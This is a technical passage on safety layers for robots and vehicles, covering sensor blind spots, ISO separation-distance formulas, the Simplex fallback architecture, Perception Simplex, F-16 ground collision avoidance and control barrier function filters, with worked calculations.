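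| Sensor | What it measures | Common blind spot | Does a dead sensor stop the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact switch | Touch | Anything that misses the bumper | Yes, if pressing the switch opens its circuit |
| Cliff sensor | Infrared light reflected from the floor | A drop in bright sunlight | Usually |
| Light curtain | Whether something interrupts a row of light beams | Somebody already behind the curtain | Yes |
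| Safety laser scanner | Distance to objects in one flat plane | Glass, and anything above or below the plane | Yes, if its self-tests catch the fault |
| Radar | Distance and approach speed | A person beside a large metal object | Only if its self-tests catch the fault |

If a contact switch is wired so that pressing it opens the circuit, a broken wire has the same effect as a collision and stops the robot. With a switch that closes the circuit when pressed, a broken wire disables the bumper, and nobody notices the fault until the robot hits something.

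Ordinary surfaces and lighting cause many sensing errors. A black rug absorbs infrared light, so a robot vacuum may treat its edge as a cliff and refuse to cross. Sunlight can cause the more serious error of missing a real drop, because it contains infrared light that a crude sensor may register as a reflection from the floor. Better sensors flash their lamp at a fixed rate and ignore steady light, although very strong sunlight can still overwhelm the detector. A laser scanner pointed at a glass door may measure the distance to the wall behind it. A shiny surface beside a light curtain can reflect a beam around somebody's hand, so the beam still reaches its receiver.

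A sensor's range matters as much as its reliability. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot skin that senses nearby objects electrically, but only from two to five centimetres away. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers five centimetres in about 31 milliseconds, so this skin can prevent contact only if the arm stops almost at once.

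### How far away the sensor has to detect a person

The international standard ISO 13855 specifies how far a safeguard must be from the danger it protects against. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula from the 2024 edition:

S = K × T + D_DS + Z

K is the speed at which a person approaches, 1.6 metres per second for walking or 2 for a reaching arm. T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped, plus a tolerance. An engineer who measures T must use the longest of ten measurements. D_DS allows for someone reaching over, through or under the detection field, according to the trade publication Controls Drives Automation. Z covers other errors, such as measurement uncertainty and brakes that weaken with age. The result must be at least 100 millimetres.

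This version assumes the danger stays in one place. According to a preview of the standard published by SIST (2025), the Slovenian standards body, the 2024 edition adds a calculation for moving machinery that includes the distance the machine travels before it stops.

Robot arms already had a similar rule, called *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, the specification that also set the force limits for contact. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that its formulas are now in a mandatory annex of ISO 10218-2:2025. Himmelsbach and colleagues give the required distance as

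S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C is how far a hand can enter the detection field before the sensor responds. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives times for a real arm, which took 0.10 seconds to react to a stop signal and 0.43 seconds to stop. Suppose that this arm is moving towards a person at 1 metre per second and brakes at a constant rate. With illustrative allowances for intrusion and measurement error, the distance is:

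| Part | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.10 + 0.43) | 0.848 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.10 | 0.100 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.43 | 0.215 m |
| Intrusion | assumed | 0.200 m |
| Measurement errors | assumed | 0.100 m |
| Total | | 1.463 m |

More than half of this distance comes from the person's own walking. The person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, so another 100 milliseconds of reaction time adds 0.26 metres. The total rises to 1.72 metres, and a circular protected zone would take up 39 percent more floor. For a machine that stays in one place, the same delay adds 0.16 metres.

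A slow sensor can cause such a delay. If a scanner takes ten readings a second, somebody may step into its field just after one reading and go undetected until the next. The designer has to add that wait to the time the electronics and brakes take.

Published figures also need checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 metres, before allowances for the sensor, for an arm with a top speed of 5 metres per second. It assumes that the arm stops in 100 milliseconds and travels 50 millimetres while doing so. But an arm that slows steadily from that speed to a stop in 100 milliseconds travels 250 millimetres, which would raise the total to about 0.44 metres.

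A robot that can measure a person's distance continuously doesn't have to choose between full speed and a complete stop. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the rule to give the highest permitted speed at a distance S:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's braking rate, T is its reaction time and C now stands for all the allowances together. The arm in the example could move at 0.59 metres per second when the person is a metre away, and would have to stand still when the person is within 0.46 metres.

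Factories more often surround the robot with a light curtain and stop it when somebody crosses, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). The paper also cites methods that let a robot keep moving with a person only about 0.2 metres away. These methods calculate every position that the person and the robot could reach in the next moment and check that the two regions don't overlap. The robot needs continuous measurements of the person's position to do this, so it has to stop if it loses track of the person.

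### Missed hazards and false activations

A more sensitive trigger misses fewer hazards but fires more often when nothing is wrong (a *false activation*). When real hazards are rare, false activations can outnumber correct ones even if the trigger is very accurate.

For example, suppose that a warehouse robot passes a million objects, of which 100 are real hazards. Its trigger detects 99 percent of hazards and ignores 99.9 percent of harmless objects. The robot stops for 99 of the hazards and for about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless objects, so only 9 percent of its stops are for real hazards. To raise that share to half, the trigger would have to ignore about 99.99 percent of harmless objects.

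The trigger can still be worthwhile. If each needless stop lasts ten seconds, a thousand of them take less than three hours in total, which is a reasonable delay to accept for avoiding 99 possible injuries. On a motorway, however, each needless stop could cause a crash.

A common remedy is to require two detections in a row. If the false readings were independent, the million objects would then cause about one false activation, and the trigger would still catch 98 of the 100 hazards. But waiting for a second reading may take 100 milliseconds, which adds 0.26 metres to the distance the arm in the example needs. False readings are also often not independent, since a reflection from a wet floor may last for many readings.

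Another way to reduce false activations is to recognise harmless objects. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that existing sensors do not distinguish a driverless cart from a person, so the robot stops for both. They propose using thermal cameras to tell people from machines and allowing machines to come closer. In their tests, the cameras could detect a person up to four metres away. But clothing weakens the heat signal, so this method adds the risk that the robot will mistake a heavily clothed worker for a cart and let that worker come too close.

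### A geometric detector beneath a learned one

Self-driving cars use neural networks to recognise vehicles, pedestrians and other objects. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes that had public investigation reports. In three of them, the car failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash cushion in its path. In the fourth, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them.

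The researchers, including Simplex developer Lui Sha, argue that a car can avoid a collision by locating the occupied parts of the road, without classifying whether the obstacle is a pram or a fallen tree. They therefore placed a simple lidar detector beneath the learned driving system.

A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers. On a flat road, each laser hits the ground a little farther away than the one below it. When a laser hits the back of a car, the point it hits is higher than the one below but hardly any farther away, so the line between the two points is steep. The detector marks an obstacle when the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. Engineers can use this geometry to calculate the height of the shortest obstacle the detector will always detect at a given distance, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network.

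The safety layer compares the two sets of detections. If the simple detector finds an obstacle that the learned system has missed, and the car could hit it within its stopping time, the layer brakes. The guarantee holds only below a certain speed. If the detector is sure to find an obstacle at distance D, after subtracting a safety margin, the maximum speed v satisfies

D = vL + v²/2a

where L is the computing delay and a is the braking rate. With a delay of 0.01 seconds and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, Bansal and colleagues calculate a limit of 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. This implies a D of only about 21 metres for the back of a sedan, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres.

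The assumed delay is too short. In the researchers' own measurements, detection took up to 38 milliseconds and the subsequent checks up to 10. Using the total of 48 milliseconds lowers the limit to about 17.4 metres per second. Waiting up to 100 milliseconds for the next lidar scan would lower it further, to about 16.7.

The detector's designers tested it on recordings from 16 clear-weather scenes published by the self-driving company Waymo. Among the labelled objects, 7,565 posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison classed 7,402 of these as detected and 163 as possible misses. After inspecting the 163 by hand, the designers attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the detector splitting one vehicle into several pieces, leaving no true misses. This is good evidence that the detector works in clear weather, but the designers judged the doubtful cases themselves, and the same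 vehicle can appear in many successive frames, so the number of independent tests was much smaller than 7,565.

About 2,400 other simulations had a stationary vehicle ahead of the car, which started 10 to 100 metres away at 5 to 40 metres per second. When the learned system missed the vehicle and the car was below the speed limit, the safety layer did as well as braking immediately. Above the limit, it had more collisions than immediate braking.

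The detector cannot tell a child from a cardboard box, and its guarantee does not cover obstacles moving towards the car. It also needs a point on the road in front of the obstacle. The nearest such point for Waymo's roof lidar is 6.7 metres away, so a detector using only that sensor could not have found the pedestrian under the Cruise car. Fog, smoke, glass and very dark surfaces can also cause it to fail. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, so a range of 75 metres falls to 75 centimetres in dense fog.

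The layer protects only against obstacles the learned system fails to detect. If the learned system detects a deer and drives into it anyway, the layer does not brake. The researchers chose this because hitting the deer may be safer than swerving or stopping in traffic, and their simple layer cannot compare those risks. This choice leaves the car unprotected when the learned system detects an obstacle but plans badly.

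### Letting the two detectors share information

Another problem with Perception Simplex is that it brakes for obstacles that are close to the car's path but not in it. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this by giving the safety layer the lane markings found by the learned system. The layer still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but for one in the next lane it only releases the accelerator.

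They ran each test ten times in simulation. With an undetected obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system always hit it, and both safety layers always stopped in time. With an obstacle in the next lane, no car crashed, but the results differed:

| System | Routes completed | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
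| Synergistic Simplex | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The new layer can also report a missed obstacle to the planner so the planner can steer around it. In a separate test with a different planner, the car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane. The tests are promising but small, and the researchers assumed stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane markings.

Using the learned system's lane markings creates a new risk, because wrong markings could cause the layer to place an obstacle in the next lane. The researchers prove that their guarantee holds if only obstacle detection fails. They describe the added risk when the lane markings are also wrong as marginal, but under their formula it can be large. Suppose that wrong lane markings alone lead to unsafe driving 10 percent of the time, that a missed obstacle does so 90 percent of the time, and that wrong markings cause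 the safety layer to misplace the obstacle half the time. With both faults present, the chance of unsafe driving is 10 percent under Perception Simplex and about 50 percent under Synergistic Simplex.

How often both fail together is therefore crucial. In the main tests, one learned model produced both the obstacle detections and the lane markings from the same cameras and lidar. The researchers treat these outputs as independent because neither feeds into the other, but glare or an unfamiliar road could plausibly corrupt both.

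### What the designer should write down

1. The quantity measured. "Distance to the nearest object at shin height" is better than "presence of people", because it makes clear that the sensor will miss somebody leaning in over its beam.

2. The range. This is the distance at which the sensor reliably detects the smallest and darkest object that matters, in the worst conditions in which the machine may operate. It has to be at least the calculated separation distance.

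3. The latency, from the moment a hazard appears until braking starts. It includes the longest wait for a new reading.

4. The response to a lost signal. If the layer tolerates two missing readings, 50 milliseconds apart, before it stops the machine, those 100 milliseconds belong in the latency.

5. The parts shared with the primary controller, including sensors, power supplies and software. Perception Simplex uses a separate algorithm but can share a lidar with the learned system, so mud on one window could blind both. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, a single fault that disables two protections they had counted as independent. A separate radar or bumper switch would still work with mud on the lidar.

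## Building a simple fallback controller and the rule for switching to it

When a sensor detects a hazard in time, the safety layer still has to bring the machine to its safe state. A warehouse robot may need only a brake, but an aircraft or a balancing machine needs a fallback controller that keeps steering. The designer then has to work out the last moment at which that controller can take over and still succeed.

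### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's Simplex architecture pairs an unverified primary controller with a verified fallback. A decision module chooses which controller's command reaches the motors.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program sorts correctly, but can't prove this for a faster, more complicated one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, remove or alter items. A short check then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, however bad the fast program is, and the whole process never takes much longer than the timer's limit plus the slow program's running time.

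Moving machines are harder, because often nobody can test whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is an easier check, in which the decision module works out where the command would take the machine and accepts the command if the fallback controller could still recover from there. A poor command may pass this check and waste fuel, but the fallback controller will still be able to recover.

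Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha counts the 747 laws as simple because engineers understand them well. That understanding is weaker evidence than a proof, and it comes from experience with a different aircraft.

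According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software do not corrupt the fallback controller or the decision module, that both run on time, and that the fallback works despite every fault the designers have assumed can occur.

### The last moment to brake before a wall

A vehicle travelling towards a wall at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if its fallback controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is the speed and b is the braking rate. Phan, Grosu and colleagues use the same formula for a small rover in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. They call the states in which the rover still has room to brake the *recoverable region*, which is the safe set for one particular fallback controller.

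Switching at 10 metres would be too late, because a decision module checks the state only at intervals. Suppose that it checks every 0.1 seconds and that the primary controller can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. After a command passes the check, the vehicle may speed up for a whole period before the module can intervene. With a period T and an acceleration p, the distance it needs is

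D = vT + ½pT² + (v + pT)²/2b

The first two terms give the distance travelled during the period, which is 1.01 metres here. The vehicle is then moving at 10.2 metres per second and needs another 10.40 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch if the wall is less than about 11.4 metres away.

If the wall is 11.5 metres away, the module lets the command through. At the next check, the wall is 10.49 metres away and the vehicle is moving at 10.2 metres per second. Another period of acceleration would leave too little room to stop, so the module switches to the fallback controller, and the vehicle stops about 9 centimetres from the wall.

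A simpler rule would check only whether the vehicle can still stop from its current position. At 10.49 metres it can, so this rule would allow one more period of acceleration. The vehicle would then brake too late and hit the wall at about 3.7 metres per second.

A longer period makes a large difference:

| Decision period | Travel before braking | Speed when braking starts | Braking distance | Distance at which to switch |
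|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.01 m | 10.2 m/s | 10.4 m | 11.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 5.25 m | 11 m/s | 12.1 m | 17.4 m |
| 1 s | 11 m | 12 m/s | 14.4 m | 25.4 m |

With a one-second period, the layer has to intervene more than twice as far from the wall, although the brakes are the same. Any delay in the sensor or the brakes adds to these distances.

The formula assumes the worst command the primary controller could give. If the module examines the actual command, it can wait longer before switching. A vehicle that holds a steady 10 metres per second for the next 0.1 seconds needs only 11 metres. Phan and colleagues check their rover by simulating one time step with the proposed command.

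### Using an energy-like function to find the recoverable region

A braking distance is easy to calculate because the vehicle only moves along a line towards the wall. For a machine that has to balance or steer back to a path, several positions and speeds may matter at once. Engineers often combine them into one number, called a *Lyapunov function*, which resembles the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction. The marble keeps losing energy, so it can never climb higher than its starting energy allows.

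For example, suppose that a cart has to stay within 1 metre of a painted line. Let x be its distance from the line in metres, counted as negative on the left, and let v be its sideways speed in metres per second. The fallback controller gives it a sideways acceleration of −x − v, which pulls it towards the line and damps its motion. A suitable Lyapunov function is

V = 1.5x² + xv + v²

Under this controller, V changes at the rate −(x² + v²), so it falls until the cart is at rest on the line. The smallest value V can have at the 1-metre limit is 1.25. If V is below 1.25 when the fallback takes over, the cart can't reach the limit, because V would first have to rise.

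The decision module now only has to calculate V for the state that the next command would produce and compare it with 1.25. When the cart is on the line, the rule allows a sideways speed of up to 1.12 metres per second. But solving the equations of motion directly shows that the fallback could recover from 1.83 metres per second. The rule is safe but too strict, so the module switches to the fallback earlier than necessary.

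### A pendulum and a rover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) used a Lyapunov function to protect a Furuta pendulum, a laboratory machine in which a motor turns a horizontal arm. A pole at the end of the arm swings freely and must be kept upright. The primary controller was a small neural network. The fallback multiplied the errors in two angles and two speeds by fixed numbers and added the results to set the motor voltage.

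The researchers scaled their function to equal 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The fallback took over when the value reached 1 and handed control back to the network when it fell below 0.1. This gap kept the two controllers from switching back and forth rapidly. In one test, the network began to lose the pole's balance after a strong push. The fallback steadied the pole, and then the network resumed control.

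Calculating the function took less than half a microsecond, but the network's answer took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, including communication. The safety layer therefore also checks that a fresh answer has arrived.

The researchers left out the one-step prediction because computing time was short and their estimated region was much smaller than the true one. Their module therefore examined only the present state, like the simpler rule that would let the vehicle hit the wall. They also simulated points along that estimated region's edge with the model's parameters varied by 5 percent, and the fallback recovered from all of them. This makes the omission reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but the system then depends on a margin that nobody has proved is large enough.

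For a rover driving down a corridor, the researchers replaced the Lyapunov function with three zones based on lidar distances. The outer zone capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second, and the middle zone capped it at 1 metre per second. In the inner zone, the rover stopped and needed a person's approval to restart. The rover stopped short of a wall when the primary controller drove it forward at nearly its top speed of 3 metres per second. It also braked within one 0.1-second lidar period when somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it.

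In a simulated cyber-attack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to a maximum of 2 metres per second. The safety layer reduced the speed on the bends, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

The side zones had a weakness, though. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers made these zones smaller to avoid false activations. They justified this partly by saying that the network never commanded more than 1 metre per second, but their simulated attack removed that limit. The rover did not crash, but they had tested only the front zones at top speed.

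### Calculating the region in advance or checking while running

If the safe region is calculated in advance, the machine only has to check whether its next state is inside it. However, the calculation has to cover every condition the machine may meet, which tends to make the region small. The alternative is to simulate the fallback controller while the machine is running. Hobbs and colleagues describe this approach for machines whose safe region is hard to write down but whose emergency manoeuvre is known, such as a car braking as hard as it can.

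Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take this further and drop the requirement for a verified fallback. Their system repeats four steps:

1. The primary controller proposes the next command.
2. The fallback controller adds a series of commands that should bring the machine to a condition in which it can stay safe forever.
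3. The decision module simulates this whole plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command, which is the one the primary controller wanted.
4. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command from the last safe plan.

The machine always has a safe plan, even if both controllers are faulty. It starts with one, and the decision module replaces that plan only with another safe one. After the machine carries out the first command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe. This proof assumes that the decision module is correct and that the model of the machine is accurate.

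A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove that their module never overrules the primary controller if that controller's commands are always recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

In a simulated test of the method, twelve robots started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The module rejected the proposed plan 10 times, and every robot reached its target. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724 units, just above the limit of 1.7.

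They then simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback used neural networks derived from a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which its designers had intended mainly for encounters between two aircraft. The table gives the smallest distance between any two aircraft, with a required separation of 1,500 feet:

| Aircraft | The networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
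|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly much closer to their intended routes. With fifteen, the safety margin was only half a foot. That is enough in a simulation with an exact model, but real aircraft would need a larger required separation to allow for errors in their measured positions.

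Computing time could also be a problem. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the module made a decision every two seconds. If the laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight between decisions, but crossing the 90,000-foot circle took nearly two minutes. If the check ran out of time, the aircraft would remain safe by following their stored plan, but the primary controller would not control them until a later check finished. Faster code or several processors would help.

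### Several fallback controllers and an imperfect model

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path. How well a fallback controller can return the robot to the path depends on how sharply the path curves, so the researchers calculated a separate recoverable region for each range of curvature. This took a laptop about 100 minutes for each fallback controller. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the regions that apply. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, out of a 50-millisecond period.

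The robot also has two fallback controllers. One drives at up to 1 metre per second and can recover from more states, and the other drives at up to 1.5 metres per second and usually recovers faster. The primary controller keeps control as long as either fallback could recover. During a recovery, the robot can switch from the slower fallback to the faster one.

The researchers simulated 1,000 runs for each arrangement, with a fault that reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds. With both fallbacks available, the robot was 0.44 metres from the path on average when the layer took over. With only one, the average was 0.41 or 0.39 metres, depending on which fallback was available. The second fallback therefore let the primary controller take the robot only slightly farther from the path before the layer took over. The robot stayed within the 1-metre limit in every run.

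On the real robot, predicting one 0.05-second period ahead was far too short. The researchers repeated the tests on circular paths with longer predictions:

| How far ahead the layer predicted | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

The equations for the regions left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. A longer prediction compensates for these errors by making the layer switch earlier. But the researchers found a long enough prediction by trial, so the proof that worked in simulation was not enough on its own to keep the real robot safe. With the half-second prediction, the robot broke the limit only in tests that used both fallbacks, after the layer had switched to the faster one.

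Another test used a neural network trained on human driving, with a prediction of 0.6 seconds. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the layer intervened about once per run, not counting interventions at the start and end. Three runs are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

A model that was accurate when the machine left the factory can also become inaccurate later. If worn brakes can slow the vehicle in the wall example at only 4 metres per second squared, the layer should switch 14 metres from the wall. If it still switches at 11.4 metres, the vehicle hits the wall at about 3 metres per second.

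*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses this problem with a monitor that estimates how far the machine's motion departs from the model. A large departure triggers the fallback even if the machine is well inside its recoverable region. The fallback also has to tolerate the changed motion. The guarantee requires a known limit on how far damage can change the motion, and a minimum time between failures. It also assumes that the sensors and actuators keep working, so it would not cover a complete loss of braking.

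### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stayed in control until someone re-enabled the primary controller. If the fallback hands control back automatically, the condition for doing so must be stricter than the one for taking over, or the two controllers may alternate every few moments. When Phan and colleagues' rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the fallback takes over if the next command would leave less than 0.41 metres to an obstacle. It hands control back only when the rover has at least 0.81 metres of clearance.

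Neural Simplex also retrains the primary controller, a neural network, while the fallback is driving. The network keeps proposing commands, but these run in a simulator instead of on the real machine. Retraining heavily penalizes commands that lead to an unrecoverable state.

In 10,000 simulated runs through a field of obstacles, the fallback took over in 456. The researchers then tested the network without the safety layer from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 of these runs and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 retraining updates, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Continuing the original training for three million more samples helped less. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the improvement may be smaller in an unfamiliar environment.

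Another test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its fallback turns the pump off. Injected insulin can't be removed, so a state counts as recoverable only if the patient's blood sugar would stay above the lower limit with the pump off. The network was deliberately poorly trained at the start. The fallback intervened in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. This result is promising, but a real patient may respond to insulin differently from the simulated one.

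A network trained only on the fallback's corrected commands may come to depend on the safety layer. In a separate pendulum experiment, networks trained this way proposed an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs, while networks penalised for their own bad commands never proposed one.

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) focuses on when a car should return control from the fallback to the complex controller. Switching to the fallback has to be quick, but the car can take longer to switch back because the fallback is still driving. Before each switch back, the system simulates possible changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults. It never switches back at intersections or roundabouts, or during lane changes.

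Each system ran 30 times per track in CARLA, a driving simulator. The primary controller, a neural network that drives mainly from camera images, failed to finish any of its 30 runs on one track. Dynamic Simplex achieved a median safety score of 1, the maximum, on every track. Without sensor faults, it also switched back less often than a version that considered only the next step.

A median of 1 means that at least half the runs had a perfect score, but the worst runs could have scored much lower. The fallback was the simulator's own autopilot, which also failed some runs when it drove alone. The system decided when to switch to it using a neural network's estimate of collision risk. The experiment therefore supports planning the return carefully, but the system lacks the guarantee that a verified fallback would provide.

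### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses the same division of work in a deployed aircraft, with the pilot as the primary controller. Its fallback has to level the wings before it pulls up, because lift acts roughly at right angles to the wings. Pulling up while steeply banked would mainly turn the aircraft, and pulling up while upside down would curve its path towards the ground.

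The height needed for this manoeuvre can be calculated in the same way as the distance to the wall. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 60 degrees and 250 metres per second, and needs one second to roll level. It loses about 217 metres during the roll. If it then curves upwards with an acceleration of four times gravity, it follows a circle with a radius of v²/4g, or about 1,590 metres. It loses height equal to half that radius, about 800 metres, before it is level. The system would have to act at least 1,000 metres above the ground, and each further second of delay would add another 217 metres. These figures are illustrative, not the F-16's actual settings.

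Warnings alone could not have worked in the May 2016 rescue over Arizona, because the student had passed out while flying at over 400 knots. Hobbs and colleagues report that his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him at 12,500 feet and again at 11,000 to recover. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" just above 11,000 feet and later told him to pull up. The instructor called a third time at 9,000 feet, at about the time Auto GCAS took control.

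The aircraft had been losing more than 900 feet per second on average and had less than 3,000 feet left. At that rate, it would have hit the ground in little more than three seconds. An unconscious pilot could not have responded to a warning, so the system needed the authority to fly the aircraft itself.

Fighter pilots also dive and fly low on purpose, so a system that took over at the first sign of a dive would interfere with normal flying. Waiting until the recovery manoeuvre is nearly the last option avoids this, but leaves less room for errors in the measured height or the predicted flight path. The system took over at a workable moment in the 2016 recovery, but one dive isn't enough to establish how often it would act too late or without need. A complete takeover suited that pilot, who could do nothing, but a conscious pilot flying slightly too low may need only a small correction.

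## Correcting commands instead of taking over

A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. If a vehicle accelerates slightly too hard towards a wall, the filter reduces the acceleration, and the primary controller keeps driving.

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, describe a perfect filter, which overrides only the commands that would take the machine directly out of its largest safe set. With this filter, the primary controller could still perform as well as any safe controller. But engineers cannot calculate the perfect filter for most real robots, so practical filters either restrict the machine more than necessary or give weaker guarantees.

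### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function*, h, is a number calculated from the machine's state. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all, so the machine cannot leave.

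For a vehicle heading towards a wall, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance that would remain after full braking. Here d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and a is the maximum braking rate. If the vehicle accelerates at u, then h changes at the rate −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

Suppose the vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second, can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, and γ is 1 per second. When the wall is 20 metres away, the limit on u is zero, so the vehicle may hold its speed but not increase it. At 14 metres and the same speed, it must brake at 3 metres per second squared or more. At 10 metres, only full braking is allowed.

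At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the primary controller's, among those that satisfy the condition and that the motors and brakes can carry out. For the vehicle, this is the smaller of the commanded acceleration and the limit.

With several motors, the filter can change one part of a command and leave the rest alone. Suppose a robot is one metre from a pillar directly ahead, and its primary controller commands 1.5 metres per second forwards and 0.5 sideways. If h is the distance to the pillar and γ is 1, the filter cuts the forward speed to 1 metre per second and doesn't change the sideways speed. A robot heading straight at the pillar has no sideways speed, so it may slow to a halt in front of it and never reach its goal.

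### Early gentle braking or late hard braking

The choice of γ determines when the filter starts to act. The table shows what happens if the vehicle's primary controller tries to hold 10 metres per second all the way to the wall:

| γ (per second) | Distance at which correction begins | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 | 20 m | 3.7 m/s² |
| 2 | 15 m | 4.7 m/s² |
| 5 | 12 m | 5.0 m/s² |

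As γ grows, the filter behaves more like a switch that brakes fully at 10 metres. A low γ gives a smoother ride but slows the vehicle much earlier than necessary, which is a nuisance in a narrow warehouse.

A low γ also leaves some braking in reserve. Suppose worn brakes can deliver only 4 metres per second squared while the filter is still set for 5. With a γ of 1, the vehicle never needs to brake at more than 3.7 metres per second squared, so it stays clear of the wall. With a γ of 5, it hits the wall at about 3.7 metres per second.

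γ also has an upper limit, because a computer checks the condition only at intervals. Hsu and colleagues' proof requires γ to be less than one divided by the interval, which is 10 per second if the filter runs every 0.1 seconds. At 10, the filter could let the vehicle use up its entire margin before the next check.

Other filters start from a precomputed safe set. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) write in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that these filters typically intervene only at the edge of the set. They convert such a set into a barrier function, which gives the designer one parameter to set how early the filter acts.

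*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested a barrier filter on a simulated robot that had to cross an area full of obstacles. The robot's controller learned through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. A controller trained and run with the filter reached its goal in 98.8 percent of 1,000 random environments, compared with 51.4 percent for one trained and run without it.

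### Calculating the largest safe set

A designer can work out h for a braking vehicle from school physics, but for a walking robot it is much harder to find. *Reachability analysis* calculates the largest safe set directly. It divides the possible positions and speeds into a grid and gives each grid point a value g, the machine's present margin from the limit. It then works backwards in time, updating every point with the rule

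V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) }

where u is the command and w is a disturbance such as wind. In words, the new value is the smaller of the present margin and the best value the machine can be sure of reaching in one step, even with the worst disturbance. When the values stop changing, V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it starts at x and always acts as well as possible. The largest safe set consists of all the points where V is zero or more.

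For the vehicle without disturbances, V equals d − v²/(2a), the same function as before. Hsu and colleagues point out that V can serve as a barrier function whenever it is smooth enough.

The drawback is that the grid grows rapidly with the number of variables. With 50 values for each variable, a vehicle described by distance and speed needs 2,500 points. Six variables need about 16 billion points, and eight need about 39 trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables.

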